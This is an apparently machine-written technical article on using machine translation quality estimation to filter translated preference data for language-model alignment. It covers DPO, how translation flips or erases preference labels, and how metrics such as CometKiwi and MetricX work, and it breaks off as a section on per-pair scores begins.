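# Filtering translated alignment data with machine translation quality estimation

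## Translated preference data and the need to filter it

Quality estimation (QE) automatically predicts how good a translation is from the source text and the translation, without a human translation for comparison. Developers of language models could use it to screen training data they have translated from English. Preference data, in which each item records that one answer to a prompt is better than another, is harder to screen because a fluent and accurate translation can still remove the reason the better answer was better.

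### How a model learns from preference pairs

Alignment data are examples that developers use to teach a language model that can already predict text to follow instructions and answer as people would like. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides this training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning has the model imitate good answers, preference fine-tuning uses comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks where a program can check the result. Lambert describes preference fine-tuning as largely about style and preferences too subtle to quantify, which are hard to translate.

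Preference fine-tuning trains a model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen (better) and one marked rejected (worse). For example, a prompt might ask how long to boil an egg so that the yolk stays runny. The chosen response gives six minutes and advises cooling the egg in cold water. The rejected response gives twelve minutes, which produces a hard yolk.

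Research often uses two English preference datasets. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) trains on both HH-RLHF, which has 170,000 human comparisons of dialogue responses, and UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 pairs labeled by a model. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes how a common version of UltraFeedback is built. GPT-4 scores four responses to each prompt, the highest-scoring one becomes the chosen response, and the rejected one is picked at random from the other three. Some rejected responses are therefore nearly as good as the chosen ones, and a small translation error could presumably reverse which of the two is better.

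Most training methods turn these labels into something a network can learn through the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns every response a hidden score, its reward, and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lightly simplified:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

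Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ the rejected response (the loser), and $r(x,y)$ the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the two rewards. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal and about 0.88 when the reward of $y_w$ is higher by 2.

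A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the data, which pushes the score of each chosen response above that of the rejected one. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. The penalised objective has a known best solution, and Rafailov and colleagues solve it backwards for the reward: up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response is $\beta$ times the log of how much more likely the tuned model makes it than the starting model did. Both responses answer the same prompt, so that term cancels in the subtraction, and the loss needs only the language model itself:

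$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward model's loss again, except that an implied reward $\hat r$ stands in for the separate network's score:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting model. The set of preference pairs is $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Each training step raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one.

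The label is the only information in either loss about which response is better, so nothing else in the pair counteracts a wrong label. A corrupted pair is a translated pair whose original label a competent native speaker would no longer endorse, because of the translation or the change of language. The pair is a label flip if the rejected response has become the better one, and a lost contrast if translation has erased the difference that justified the label.

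Flipped labels and lost contrast affect DPO training differently, which follows from the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues give. It weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is the reward implied by the model in training, so pairs that the model currently ranks against their label get more weight. Suppose the model has learned from other data to give the truly better response a reward 2 higher than the other. The pair then gets a weight of about 0.12 if its label is correct and 0.88 if it is flipped. Every pair has weight 0.5 at the start of training, so this difference grows only as the model improves. When contrast is lost completely, so that the two responses are identical, the pair has no effect because the gradient terms that raise and lower the response's probability cancel. When the responses are merely similar, the model trains on whatever accidental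 difference is left.

### Why developers translate English pairs

Few other languages have preference data comparable to the English collections. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues wrote in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) that high-quality preference data is "virtually non-existent in many languages" and that human annotation is expensive and slow. *CroCo* (2026) still described preference alignment outside English as "comparatively underexplored".

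Some of what a model learns from English preference pairs carries over to other languages. Dang and colleagues found that adding pairs in the other languages helped further in an 8-billion-parameter model for 23 languages. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the tuned model's win rate against the untuned one rose from 46.4% with English-only pairs to as much as 53.4% with pairs in all 23.

Machine translation, the automatic conversion of text from one language to another, is the cheap way to get such pairs, and several recent projects rely on it:

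- Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026), in *Dicta-LM 3.0*, built a family of Hebrew models. For the DPO stage they sampled 150,000 English pairs from the preference data of Tülu 3, an open English training recipe, and translated them into Hebrew with their own 24-billion-parameter base model. Their account of this stage mentions no check that the chosen responses were still the better ones in Hebrew.
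- Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, translated 200,000 DPO examples into Hindi at the chip company NVIDIA, and did filter them, with a language model as the grader.
- Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, translated 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs with OpenAI's gpt-5-chat into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali.

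Lee and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on the English and translated pairs together, for three base models, and compared each result with the same model before preference tuning. In Chinese, Indonesian and Korean, the tuned models won between 51% and 65% of comparisons, after a correction for answer length. They won only 28% to 46% in Swahili and 25% to 35% in Bengali, so preference tuning had made them worse in those two languages. The experiment can't show whether bad translations, which filtering might remove, were the cause, because the base models may also be weak in those languages. A different training method on the same translated pairs raised one of the three models to 62% in Swahili and 54% in Bengali, so the data were evidently of some use.

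*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on the labels themselves. It used Google Translate to translate an English benchmark of preference pairs into 23 languages. Native speakers of three of these languages then judged which response was better in a sample of the pairs, with the two responses shown in random order. Before any clean-up, their choices matched the original English label in 84.1% of cases in Hindi, 86.7% in Indonesian and 80.0% in Spanish.

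Gureja and colleagues attributed most of the disagreements to annotators who preferred a helpful but harmful answer in items meant to reward a refusal. People also disagree about English pairs, so the remaining 13% to 20% is not the rate of corruption. The same study did find cases in which the preference had inverted between English and the other language, so label flips do occur, but how common they are in ordinary training data is much less clear.

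A second reason to filter, unrelated to labels, is that translated text tends to carry traces of its source language, known as translationese. A model trained on such text may reproduce them. Dang and colleagues paired responses translated from English with responses that a stronger multilingual model wrote directly in the target language. The translated response was the worse one 91% of the time, though some of that gap must reflect the difference between the two models. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the chosen responses affects DPO results far more than the quality of the rejected ones. A badly translated chosen response could therefore harm training even when the label is still correct, and QE should be good at detecting such translations.

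### Scoring translations and finding bad pairs

Reference-based evaluation compares a machine translation with a human translation of the same text, called the reference. Reference-free evaluation, or QE, uses only the source and the machine translation. *Improving Translation Quality by Selecting Better Data for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) illustrates the difference with two related metrics. COMET, a neural network trained to reproduce human quality ratings, takes a reference as input, while COMET-Kiwi works without one. Only reference-free evaluation is practical for translated preference data. A set of 150,000 pairs contains 450,000 texts, counting prompts, and anyone who could pay for human translations of all of them would not need machine translation.

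How well any such metric works depends on the language pair, meaning a source language and a target language in that order, such as English to Twi. Doubts about the metrics mostly concern low-resource languages, which have little text and little labelled data for training models. Researchers use the term broadly. Paul and colleagues apply it to Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, and Shmidman and colleagues apply it to Hebrew, for which they collected a corpus of about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody could gather nearly that much text for Twi, a language of Ghana, so a result from Hindi or Hebrew may not apply to it.

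Developers have four main ways to look for bad pairs:

- A QE filter keeps or drops a translated pair according to the QE scores of its texts.
- An LLM judge is a general language model with a prompt that tells it to rate or compare texts, whether single translations or the two responses of a pair.
- A check on the label repeats the preference judgement in the target language, for instance with a reward model, and tests whether the chosen response still wins.
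- Native annotation means that native speakers read the pair in their own language and label it themselves.

QE is attractive because it is inexpensive and needs no labels in the target language. However, a QE score estimates how well one text translates another, while the developer needs to know whether a preference still holds after translation. In Bradley-Terry terms, the translated chosen response must still have a higher reward than the translated rejected one, given the translated prompt. This depends on all three texts together, so it can fail even when each translation looks fine on its own.

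Shmidman and colleagues left one English supervised fine-tuning set untranslated because it contained style constraints that translation does not preserve, such as a demand for answers in all capitals. The same problem would affect a preference pair whose prompt asks for the capital of Kenya in capital letters, with "NAIROBI" as the chosen response and "Nairobi" as the rejected one. Hebrew has no capital letters, so a faithful translator would write the same word for both. Both translations would deserve a high score, but the pair would no longer show which response is better.

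In the egg example, the quality scores can also fall while the preference survives. This happens if a poor system translates both responses into broken grammar but keeps the numbers, since six minutes is still right and twelve still wrong. If the system instead mistranslates one word of the prompt, turning "runny" into "firm", twelve minutes becomes the correct answer and the label is now wrong, even though both responses are translated perfectly. A filter that scored only the responses could not catch this error.

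These examples show that translation quality does not always indicate whether a preference label is still correct after translation. They do not show how often this mismatch occurs. A QE filter could still be useful if most pairs with corrupted labels also contain bad translations.

### A commoner use of QE with preference data

Much of the published work that combines QE with preference data uses QE scores to create preferences between rival translations to train better translation systems, rather than to filter translated preference data.

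Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, collected up to six machine translations of each source text and labelled the one with the highest QE score as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. This gave them 18,000 pairs across 18 translation directions. Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025), in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, did much the same for English to Slovene with translations from two models. Where neither translation had an obvious fault, such as being in the wrong language, they chose the one with the higher COMET-Kiwi score, provided the scores differed by more than 0.05. Both groups then trained translation models on their pairs with DPO or a similar method, and the models' translations improved.

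When QE is used to train translation models, the prompt is a request to translate, the responses are translations, and the better response is by definition the better translation, so QE measures the same quality as the label. In translated alignment data, the label comes from a person or model that compared two English answers for helpfulness, accuracy or safety, none of which QE measures directly. The success of QE in training translation models is therefore weak evidence that it can find corrupted preference pairs.

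Quality estimation is only modestly reliable even for judging translations, the task it was designed for. Agrawal and colleagues had a professional linguist rate five good translations of each of 200 texts for English to German, and had another linguist do the same for Chinese to English. The metric they later used picked a translation that the linguist had rated best or joint best 47.0% of the time for English to German and 48.7% for Chinese to English. Differences between good translations are small, and a filter mostly needs to separate bad translations from sound ones, which should be easier. But a rule that relied on slight differences in score between the chosen and the rejected response would use the metric where it is least reliable.

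## How translation damages a preference pair

A preference label records a difference between two responses, so translation endangers the label mainly when it treats the two unequally. Suppose translation lowers the reward of the chosen response by $d_w$ and that of the rejected response by $d_l$, with a negative value where the translation improves on the original. In Bradley-Terry terms, the gap between the two rewards in the new language is then

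$$\text{translated gap} = \big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) - (d_w - d_l)$$

The preference label stays correct if the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses is clearly positive after translation. A gap near zero means the pair has lost its contrast, and a negative gap means a label flip. A pair with an original gap of 2 keeps that gap if both responses lose 3 points of quality, but its gap falls to −0.5 if the chosen response loses 3 and the rejected one loses only 0.5. The label is flipped in the second case even though the translations are better on average.

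### Kinds of damage

A weak translation system often damages both responses about equally. In the egg example, a poor Spanish translation might give "Hervir huevo seis minuto" and "Hervir huevo doce minuto" ("boil egg six minute" and "boil egg twelve minute"). The label is still correct, so training teaches the right preference, though it also raises the likelihood of an ungrammatical sentence. The contrast disappears only if the damage is so severe that readers can't tell the two answers apart.

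A translation error in the chosen response alone can make the rejected response the better one. Suppose a parent asks whether a six-month-old can eat honey. The chosen response is "Do not give honey before the first birthday", and the rejected one is the vaguer "It may be best to wait a while". If the translation system drops the single word "no", the Spanish is still fluent but reads "Dé miel antes del primer cumpleaños" ("Give honey before the first birthday"). The vague answer is now better, and the original label would train the model to give dangerous advice.

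Contrast can also vanish because the translation system improves the rejected response. If the chosen response is "It has been raining since Monday" and the rejected one is "It rain since Monday", a fluent German translation of both is "Es regnet seit Montag". The translation removes the grammatical mistake that the label was based on. General language models probably make such repairs more often than older translation systems, since they tend to write fluent text whatever the input.

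Inconsistent word choice between the prompt and a response can flip the label too. Suppose someone asks how to store a baseball bat over the winter, and the Spanish prompt correctly uses "bate". The chosen response, "Keep the bat somewhere dry", becomes "Guarde el murciélago en un lugar seco", where "murciélago" means the animal. The rejected response, "Leave it in the car", contains no ambiguous word and still makes sense. Each Spanish sentence is a possible translation of its English source, so a reader can spot the error only by comparing the texts. Translating the prompt and responses together should help, because the system can then use the same word throughout. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, did this when they translated a benchmark of preference pairs about images, putting the question and both responses into a single request to reduce the number of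 requests.

In the extreme case, the prompt and a response are in different languages. *CroCo* tested this with DPO on pairs whose two responses were in different languages. Training worked best when the prompt was in the language of the chosen response, with gains or ties in every language except Italian. The largest gains were about one point, and in Italian, which had four evaluation sets, the opposite arrangement did much better. This modestly supports keeping the prompt consistent with the chosen response in particular.

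Code, numbers and layout carry meaning that a translation system may wrongly change or wrongly keep. Suppose a prompt asks for a Python command that displays "hello". The chosen response is `print("hello")`, and the rejected one lacks the closing bracket. If the system translates `print` as `imprimir`, neither command runs and the contrast is lost. Leaving a number unchanged can also damage a pair. Suppose a prompt asks how many kilograms are in 1250 grams, and the chosen English response is "1.250 kg". German uses a point to separate thousands, so in a German translation the same text means 1250 kilograms. A rejected answer of "2 kg" is then much closer to the truth, and the label favours the worse response.

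Some prompts depend on English itself. Gureja and colleagues removed such prompts from M-RewardBench, along with coding tasks such as Excel functions. One removed prompt asked for two rhymes for "moon", and the chosen response was "soon" and "loon". In Spanish, "moon" is "luna" and "soon" is "pronto", so an accurate translation makes the right answer wrong. The English benchmark has 2,985 pairs and each translated version has 2,869, so they apparently removed about 4%. Training data with more code or language exercises would presumably lose more. Translated data can also have technical faults. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) reports translation errors and garbled character encoding in many existing Chinese and Hindi versions of three English benchmarks.

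Finally, a faithful translation can still produce a corrupted pair when readers of the new language have different preferences. Suppose a prompt asks what to bring to a dinner at a colleague's home, with wine as the chosen answer and a box of sweets as the rejected one. Many readers of an accurate Arabic translation don't drink alcohol and would prefer the sweets. The reward function has changed, so a better translation can't correct the label.

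Such preferences are partly shared among speakers of a language. *CARE* (2025) collected judgements on culture-specific questions from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, and other native speakers of each language gave closely correlated ratings. However, most annotators were international students, whose views may differ from those of people who have never lived abroad.

### Measurements of how often labels survive

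M-RewardBench is the most direct measurement, although it dates from 2024. Gureja and colleagues measured how often native speakers agreed with the original labels before and after cleaning the data.

| Language | Agreement before clean-up | Agreement after clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% |

Neither column gives a corruption rate. Gureja and colleagues blamed most of the early disagreement on annotator error in safety items, so they discussed the items with the annotators and updated labels to match what those items were meant to test. The later figures therefore partly reflect this discussion and don't independently confirm that 94% to 98% of labels survived translation. Spanish had the lowest agreement before the update and the highest after it, which would be odd if translation quality were the main cause of the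 disagreement, since Spanish is among the best-resourced languages for machine translation.

A check of the English labels gives a rough baseline. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) took the 50 items from RewardBench, the English original, that strong reward models most often got wrong. Three annotators labelled each item, and their majority vote matched the original label on 49 of the 50 (98%), so the English labels seem sound even on hard items. Translation can't explain the whole gap between 98% and the 80% to 87% before clean-up, because these annotators were doctoral students in language technology and a majority vote removes individual slips.

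Gureja and colleagues also had co-authors who are native or expert speakers of Indonesian or Spanish label 50 random items. They describe some of the disagreements as preference inversion. In one Indonesian example, a user asks for the best way to "destroy" an opponent at chess. One response gives chess advice and the other refuses to help hurt anyone. In another, an anxious user asks about valerian root or kava, and again one response helps and the other refuses. English speakers might disagree about these items too, so the examples don't show that translation or culture reversed the preference.

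Gureja and colleagues kept the labels fixed and changed the translator. They translated the benchmark with Google Translate and with NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model from Meta that they considered weaker. Reward models agreed with the original labels 1 to 3 percentage points more often on the Google version.

Laskar and colleagues found a larger effect in 2026. They translated an English benchmark into 24 languages with three of Google's Gemini models and had Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model that reads both images and text, pick the better response. Its accuracy, averaged over the languages, fell with the average COMET-Kiwi score of the translations:

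| Translator | Average COMET-Kiwi score | Judge's agreement with original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.74 | 58.1% |

This is encouraging for QE, but it compares three averages and doesn't show that the low-scoring pairs were the corrupted ones. A fall in accuracy also doesn't prove that labels became wrong, because the judge may just be less accurate on poor text. A judge can err even when the text is good. Laskar and colleagues give an example in which one response invents an inscription on a bench. The French translation is accurate and the label is still correct, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, acting as the judge, picked the right response in English and the wrong one in French.

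They checked the translations by translating them back into English and comparing the result with the original, since reviewers for all 24 languages were hard to find. This tests whether each text kept its meaning but doesn't show which response native speakers prefer.

### What random flips do to the training signal

The simplest model of label errors flips each label with the same probability $e$, whatever the pair contains. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, start from this model. Let $p$ be the true probability that people prefer the first of two responses. The data show that preference if the label is true and unflipped, or if it is the opposite and flipped:

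$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

Subtracting one half from both sides and collecting terms gives

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A probability of one half means no preference, so the signal is the distance from one half. Random flips at rate $e$ multiply that distance by $1-2e$, which leaves 70% of the signal when $e = 0.15$. The direction of the preference is still right for any flip rate below 50%, so more data can make up for the loss. The number of pairs needed to detect a weak preference grows roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$, so a flip rate of 15% about doubles it.

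Strong preferences shrink more than weak ones when expressed as reward gaps. For a reward gap of 2, flipping 15% of labels lowers the probability that the higher-reward response is labeled as preferred from 0.88 to 0.77, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.2. With the same flip rate, even a preference that everyone shares looks like a gap of only 1.7.

Losing the contrast in a pair reduces the signal half as much as flipping the preference. If a share $c$ of pairs loses its contrast, and the differences that remain in those pairs favour either response equally often, the signal shrinks to $1-c$ of its original size. Losing the contrast in 15% of pairs leaves 85% of the signal.

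Translation errors add to the errors already in the English labels. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of pairs in real preference datasets are noisy. If the two sources of error are independent, the fractions of the signal that remain after each one multiply. A 20% error rate in English and a 15% flip rate in translation would leave 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of the signal.

The same formula, with a judge's accuracy in place of $p$, gives a rough estimate of the flip rate in the benchmark that Laskar and colleagues translated. GPT-5 scored 81.7% in English and 80.6% in Kazakh, which they describe as low-resource. If GPT-5 judged equally well in both languages and flips were unrelated to its mistakes, a flip rate of about 1.7% would explain the difference. With only about 1,240 pairs per language, chance could also explain it. Corruption therefore seems to have been rare in this benchmark,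 which used a strong translator and human review of low-scoring translations. Many of the labels also depended on facts visible in an image, and such labels should usually remain correct after translation.

If flipped labels alone explained Qwen3-VL-32B's fall from 68.8% to 58.1%, an additional 28% of labels would have to flip. That is implausibly high, so the judge's trouble with bad text probably accounts for much of the fall.

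Experiments generally find that training tolerates a moderate number of random flips. Wang and colleagues randomly flipped labels in two English datasets, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, and had GPT-5 compare its answers with those of the model before preference training. On dialogue data from HH-RLHF, the trained model's win rate was 85.4% without added flips, 80.4% with 20% flipped and 69.8% with 40%. On a summarisation dataset, the win rates at the same flip rates were 72.2%, 64.6% and 56.1%. At a flip rate of 40%, the formula leaves only a fifth of the signal, but the model still improved because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones.

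They also tested a modified DPO loss that assumes a given rate of flipped labels. Unlike ordinary DPO, it gives almost no weight to pairs that the model ranks firmly against their label, which are often mislabelled. With 40% of labels flipped, it raised the win rate on the dialogue data from 69.8% to 85.6%.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how flipped preference labels affect reward models trained on HH-RLHF. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses was more sensitive, halving at a flip rate of 16.3% in an 86-million-parameter model and 32.6% in a 2-billion-parameter model. A developer who checked only accuracy could therefore miss a substantial loss of signal.

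Errors that change the strength of a preference but rarely its direction seem to do little harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on graded labels, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Shifting labels by one grade barely affected performance, even when they shifted every label. Average scores on RewardBench stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. A translation that only narrows the difference between two responses may be similarly harmless. However, their training method learns the boundaries between grades, so it can absorb such shifts better than ordinary DPO.

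### Why translation errors can do more harm than random flips

Translation errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that errors in preference data generally depend on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Translation adds further causes of clustering.

The flip rate depends partly on topic, since code, wordplay and questions about grammar are much harder to translate than plain factual answers. Suppose 10% of a dataset concerns code, and translation flips 60% of those pairs but no others. The overall flip rate $e$ is then 6%. If those flips were spread randomly across the dataset, the preference signal would shrink by a factor of $1-2e$, leaving 88% of it for every topic. For code, however, $e$ is 60% and the factor is −0.2. Most of the code labels are wrong, so the model learns the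 reverse of the right preference, and more data of the same kind reinforces the error. The loss that Wang and colleagues propose can't repair this, because it relies on a flip rate below one half for every kind of pair.

Translation errors also evidently affect some languages much more than others. When Laskar and colleagues replaced their best translator with their weakest, the variance of accuracy across languages rose from 1.6 to 13.2 for the smallest judge they tested, which is an increase in standard deviation from about 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points. An error rate averaged over a multilingual dataset could therefore look acceptable even when the rate for one language is high.

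Length is another likely factor. If each sentence had a 2% chance of a serious translation error, about 10% of five-sentence responses would contain one, compared with 33% of twenty-sentence responses. In a dataset whose chosen responses tend to be longer, the chosen response would contain a serious error more often, and the resulting flipped labels would train the model to prefer short answers. Random flips don't consistently favor short or long answers, but they can still make a reward model rely more on length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between response length and reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 when 30% were flipped.

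Translation should also flip close pairs most easily, because a small error is enough to outweigh a small difference in quality. Wu's experiment suggests that these flips are especially harmful. Wu flipped 30% of the labels in three ways and counted how often the smaller reward model then disagreed with one trained on clean labels:

| Pairs with flipped labels | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|
| Random 30% | about 20% |
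| The 30% with the largest reward gaps | 23% |
| The 30% with the smallest reward gaps | 40% |

Concentrating the flips on clear-cut pairs did hardly more damage than spreading them at random, so concentrating errors is not harmful in itself. The damage depended on which pairs were mislabeled. Wu flipped all of the closest pairs, but translation would flip only some of them, so translation's effect is probably smaller.

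Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, simulated label flips that depend on features of the pair, including the length of the responses and how predictable their wording is. They used DPO to train Pythia-1B, a small language model, on HH_Golden, a dataset in which chosen and rejected responses are easy to tell apart. With 10% of labels flipped, the model still ranked 93.5% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 98.9% without the simulated flips. But its answers beat those of the starting model only 34% of the time, down from 87%. With 40% flipped, it ranked only 58.6% of pairs correctly.

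Results on UltraFeedback were less clear. Ranking accuracy fell from 61.8% with 10% of labels flipped to 51.9%, close to chance, with 40% flipped, but win rates showed no steady trend. Xu and colleagues did not compare these results with random flips at the same rates, so Wu's experiment is the better evidence that the location of errors matters. Neither experiment used translated data. If the results carry over to translated data, a developer needs to know the error rate for each language, topic and length range, even when the average over the whole dataset is low.

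## How quality estimation scores become a filter for pairs

A QE metric, trained on human ratings of earlier translations, scores one translation at a time. To turn its scores into a QE filter, a developer has to decide how to combine the scores of a pair's three texts and how low a score must be for the filter to remove the pair.

### The human ratings behind the scores

Most of the ratings come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which has people judge the output of competing translation systems. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the rating methods.

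In direct assessment (DA), a rater reads a translation and gives it one score from 0 to 100. Most DA raters are not experts. WMT has DA scores for nearly 50 language pairs.

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error and give it a category and a severity. A minor error generally adds 1 point and a major error 5, so a lower total is better. If the Spanish advice about honey loses its "no" and has one awkward phrase, it would get 5 + 1 = 6 points. The lost "no" adds 5 points whether it occurs in a chosen response, where it can flip the label, or in a rejected one, where it may do no harm. MQM is more precise than DA but expensive, and WMT has MQM ratings for only seven language pairs.

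Error span annotation (ESA), which WMT introduced in 2024, combines the two methods. Raters mark the errors and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. WMT (2026) has since moved to a contrastive version, in which raters see three translations of the same text at once.

All of these ratings are noisy. In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), ten annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100, and the ten scores for each translation had a standard deviation of about 16 points on average. Training a metric on hundreds of thousands of ratings can average out some of this noise, but small differences between its scores still don't mean much.

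### How CometKiwi computes a score

CometKiwi is the metric that Laskar and colleagues used to compare translators. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, built it at the translation company Unbabel and two research institutes in Lisbon. It works in four steps:

1. The program joins the translation and its source into one sequence of tokens, with a special token at the start.
2. A multilingual encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The encoder is a network that has already trained on plain text in many languages. Because both texts are in one sequence, the vector for a Spanish word can depend on the English word it translates.
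3. The encoder has many layers (24 in two of the three encoders the team tried), and each layer produces its own version of the vectors. CometKiwi takes a weighted sum over the layers.
4. A small two-layer network, the regression head, converts the combined vector of the opening token into a single number.

In symbols, the predicted score $\hat q$ is

$$\hat q = f\Big(\lambda \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \beta_\ell\, h_\ell\Big)$$

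Here $h_\ell$ is the opening token's vector at layer $\ell$, and $L$ is the number of layers. The weights $\beta_\ell$ are non-negative and add up to 1, $\lambda$ is a scaling factor, and $f$ is the regression head. Training sets all of these, and adjusts the encoder too, so as to make the squared error small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(q - \hat q)^2$$

where $q$ is the human rating. If people rated a translation 0.9 and the model predicts 0.6, the loss is 0.045. An error twice as large would cost four times as much.

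Rei and colleagues first trained the model on 657,000 DA-rated translations in 24 language pairs, from WMT's news translation tasks of 2017 to 2019, along with human reference translations. They then tuned it on newer ratings without references, which is also how it is used. Some versions also learned to tag each translated word as correct or wrong.

The regression head in a QE metric can only use what the pretrained encoder provides, so encoder coverage, meaning whether the encoder saw the language in training, is important. Its effect differs a great deal between language pairs.

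In 2023, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues released two much larger versions in *Scaling up COMETKIWI*. These have 3.5 billion and 10.7 billion parameters, while their earlier encoder had 550 million. They trained on over 940,000 ratings in 38 language pairs, rescaled so that 1 stands for a perfect translation and 0 for a random one. A score of 0.8 is therefore a predicted rating on this scale, not an 80% chance that the translation is correct.

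The team tested the models by measuring how closely each one's ranking of translations matched the human ranking, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Averaged over eight language pairs, the correlation was 0.485 for the 2022 model, 0.555 for the largest new one and 0.594 for a combination of four. Even the highest correlation is moderate, and it measures agreement about translation quality only.

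### MetricX, xCOMET and the versions in use

MetricX, from Google, also predicts human ratings by regression. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) introduced a hybrid model that handles input with or without a reference. The mode without a reference is usually called MetricX-QE. They trained the model on DA ratings and then on a mixture of DA and MQM ratings. They also added artificial bad translations of kinds that ordinary data seldom contain, such as fluent text unrelated to the source or a translation that omits part of it. Both kinds of example could help with filtering alignment data. For example, a language model that answers a prompt instead of translating it produces fluent text that is not a translation.

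For MetricX-25, Juraska and colleagues replaced the underlying model with an encoder converted from Gemma 3, Google's open 12-billion-parameter language model. Gemma 3 supports over 140 languages, compared with 101 for the model it replaced. The regression head takes the average of all token vectors, and the input specifies both languages and the type of rating to predict. A version trained without references did nearly as well as one trained with them. On English to German, it agreed with human raters about which of two translations was better, or that they tied, in 55.0% of comparisons, compared with 55.7% for the version with references.

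xCOMET predicts both a score for the whole text and the location and severity of individual errors, as *xCOMET* (2023) describes. It accepts a reference but can run without one. In their 2023 work Rei and colleagues tried a compromise, giving xCOMET a translation from DeepL or Google Translate in place of the human reference. They ignored this substitute when a QE model scored it below 0.5. A developer with access to a second translation system could do the same for preference data.

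| Metric | Output | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | One score, higher is better | CometKiwi-22; CometKiwi-XL and -XXL (2023) |
| MetricX-QE | One error score, 0 is perfect | MetricX-24 and MetricX-25 |
| xCOMET | A score, higher is better, and marked errors with severity | xCOMET-XL and -XXL |

Researchers don't always use the latest release. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used MetricX-24 and the XXL versions of CometKiwi and xCOMET. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) used xCOMET-XL and MetricX-24 without references. Higher CometKiwi scores are better, but MetricX-24 scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst), so a developer who replaces CometKiwi with MetricX without reversing the sign would keep the worst translations.

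The 2022 CometKiwi came last of the systems listed in the WMT results for 2026 that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, with an average agreement with human ratings of 0.575. Google's general language model Gemini 3.6 Flash, also working without references, reached 0.830. Even chrF, which counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a reference, reached 0.746. Longer segments may partly explain CometKiwi's low score. According to WMT, its test segments were single sentences up to 2024, while those of 2026 contain several. Responses in preference data are also usually longer than one sentence, so the result is relevant here. The comparison does not list MetricX-25 or the larger CometKiwi models, which may do better.

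### From sentences to three scores per pair

A filter can use three scores for each preference pair: $q_x$ for the prompt, $q_w$ for the chosen response and $q_l$ for the rejected one. Each is computed from the English text and its translation. In this section, higher scores mean better estimated translation quality.

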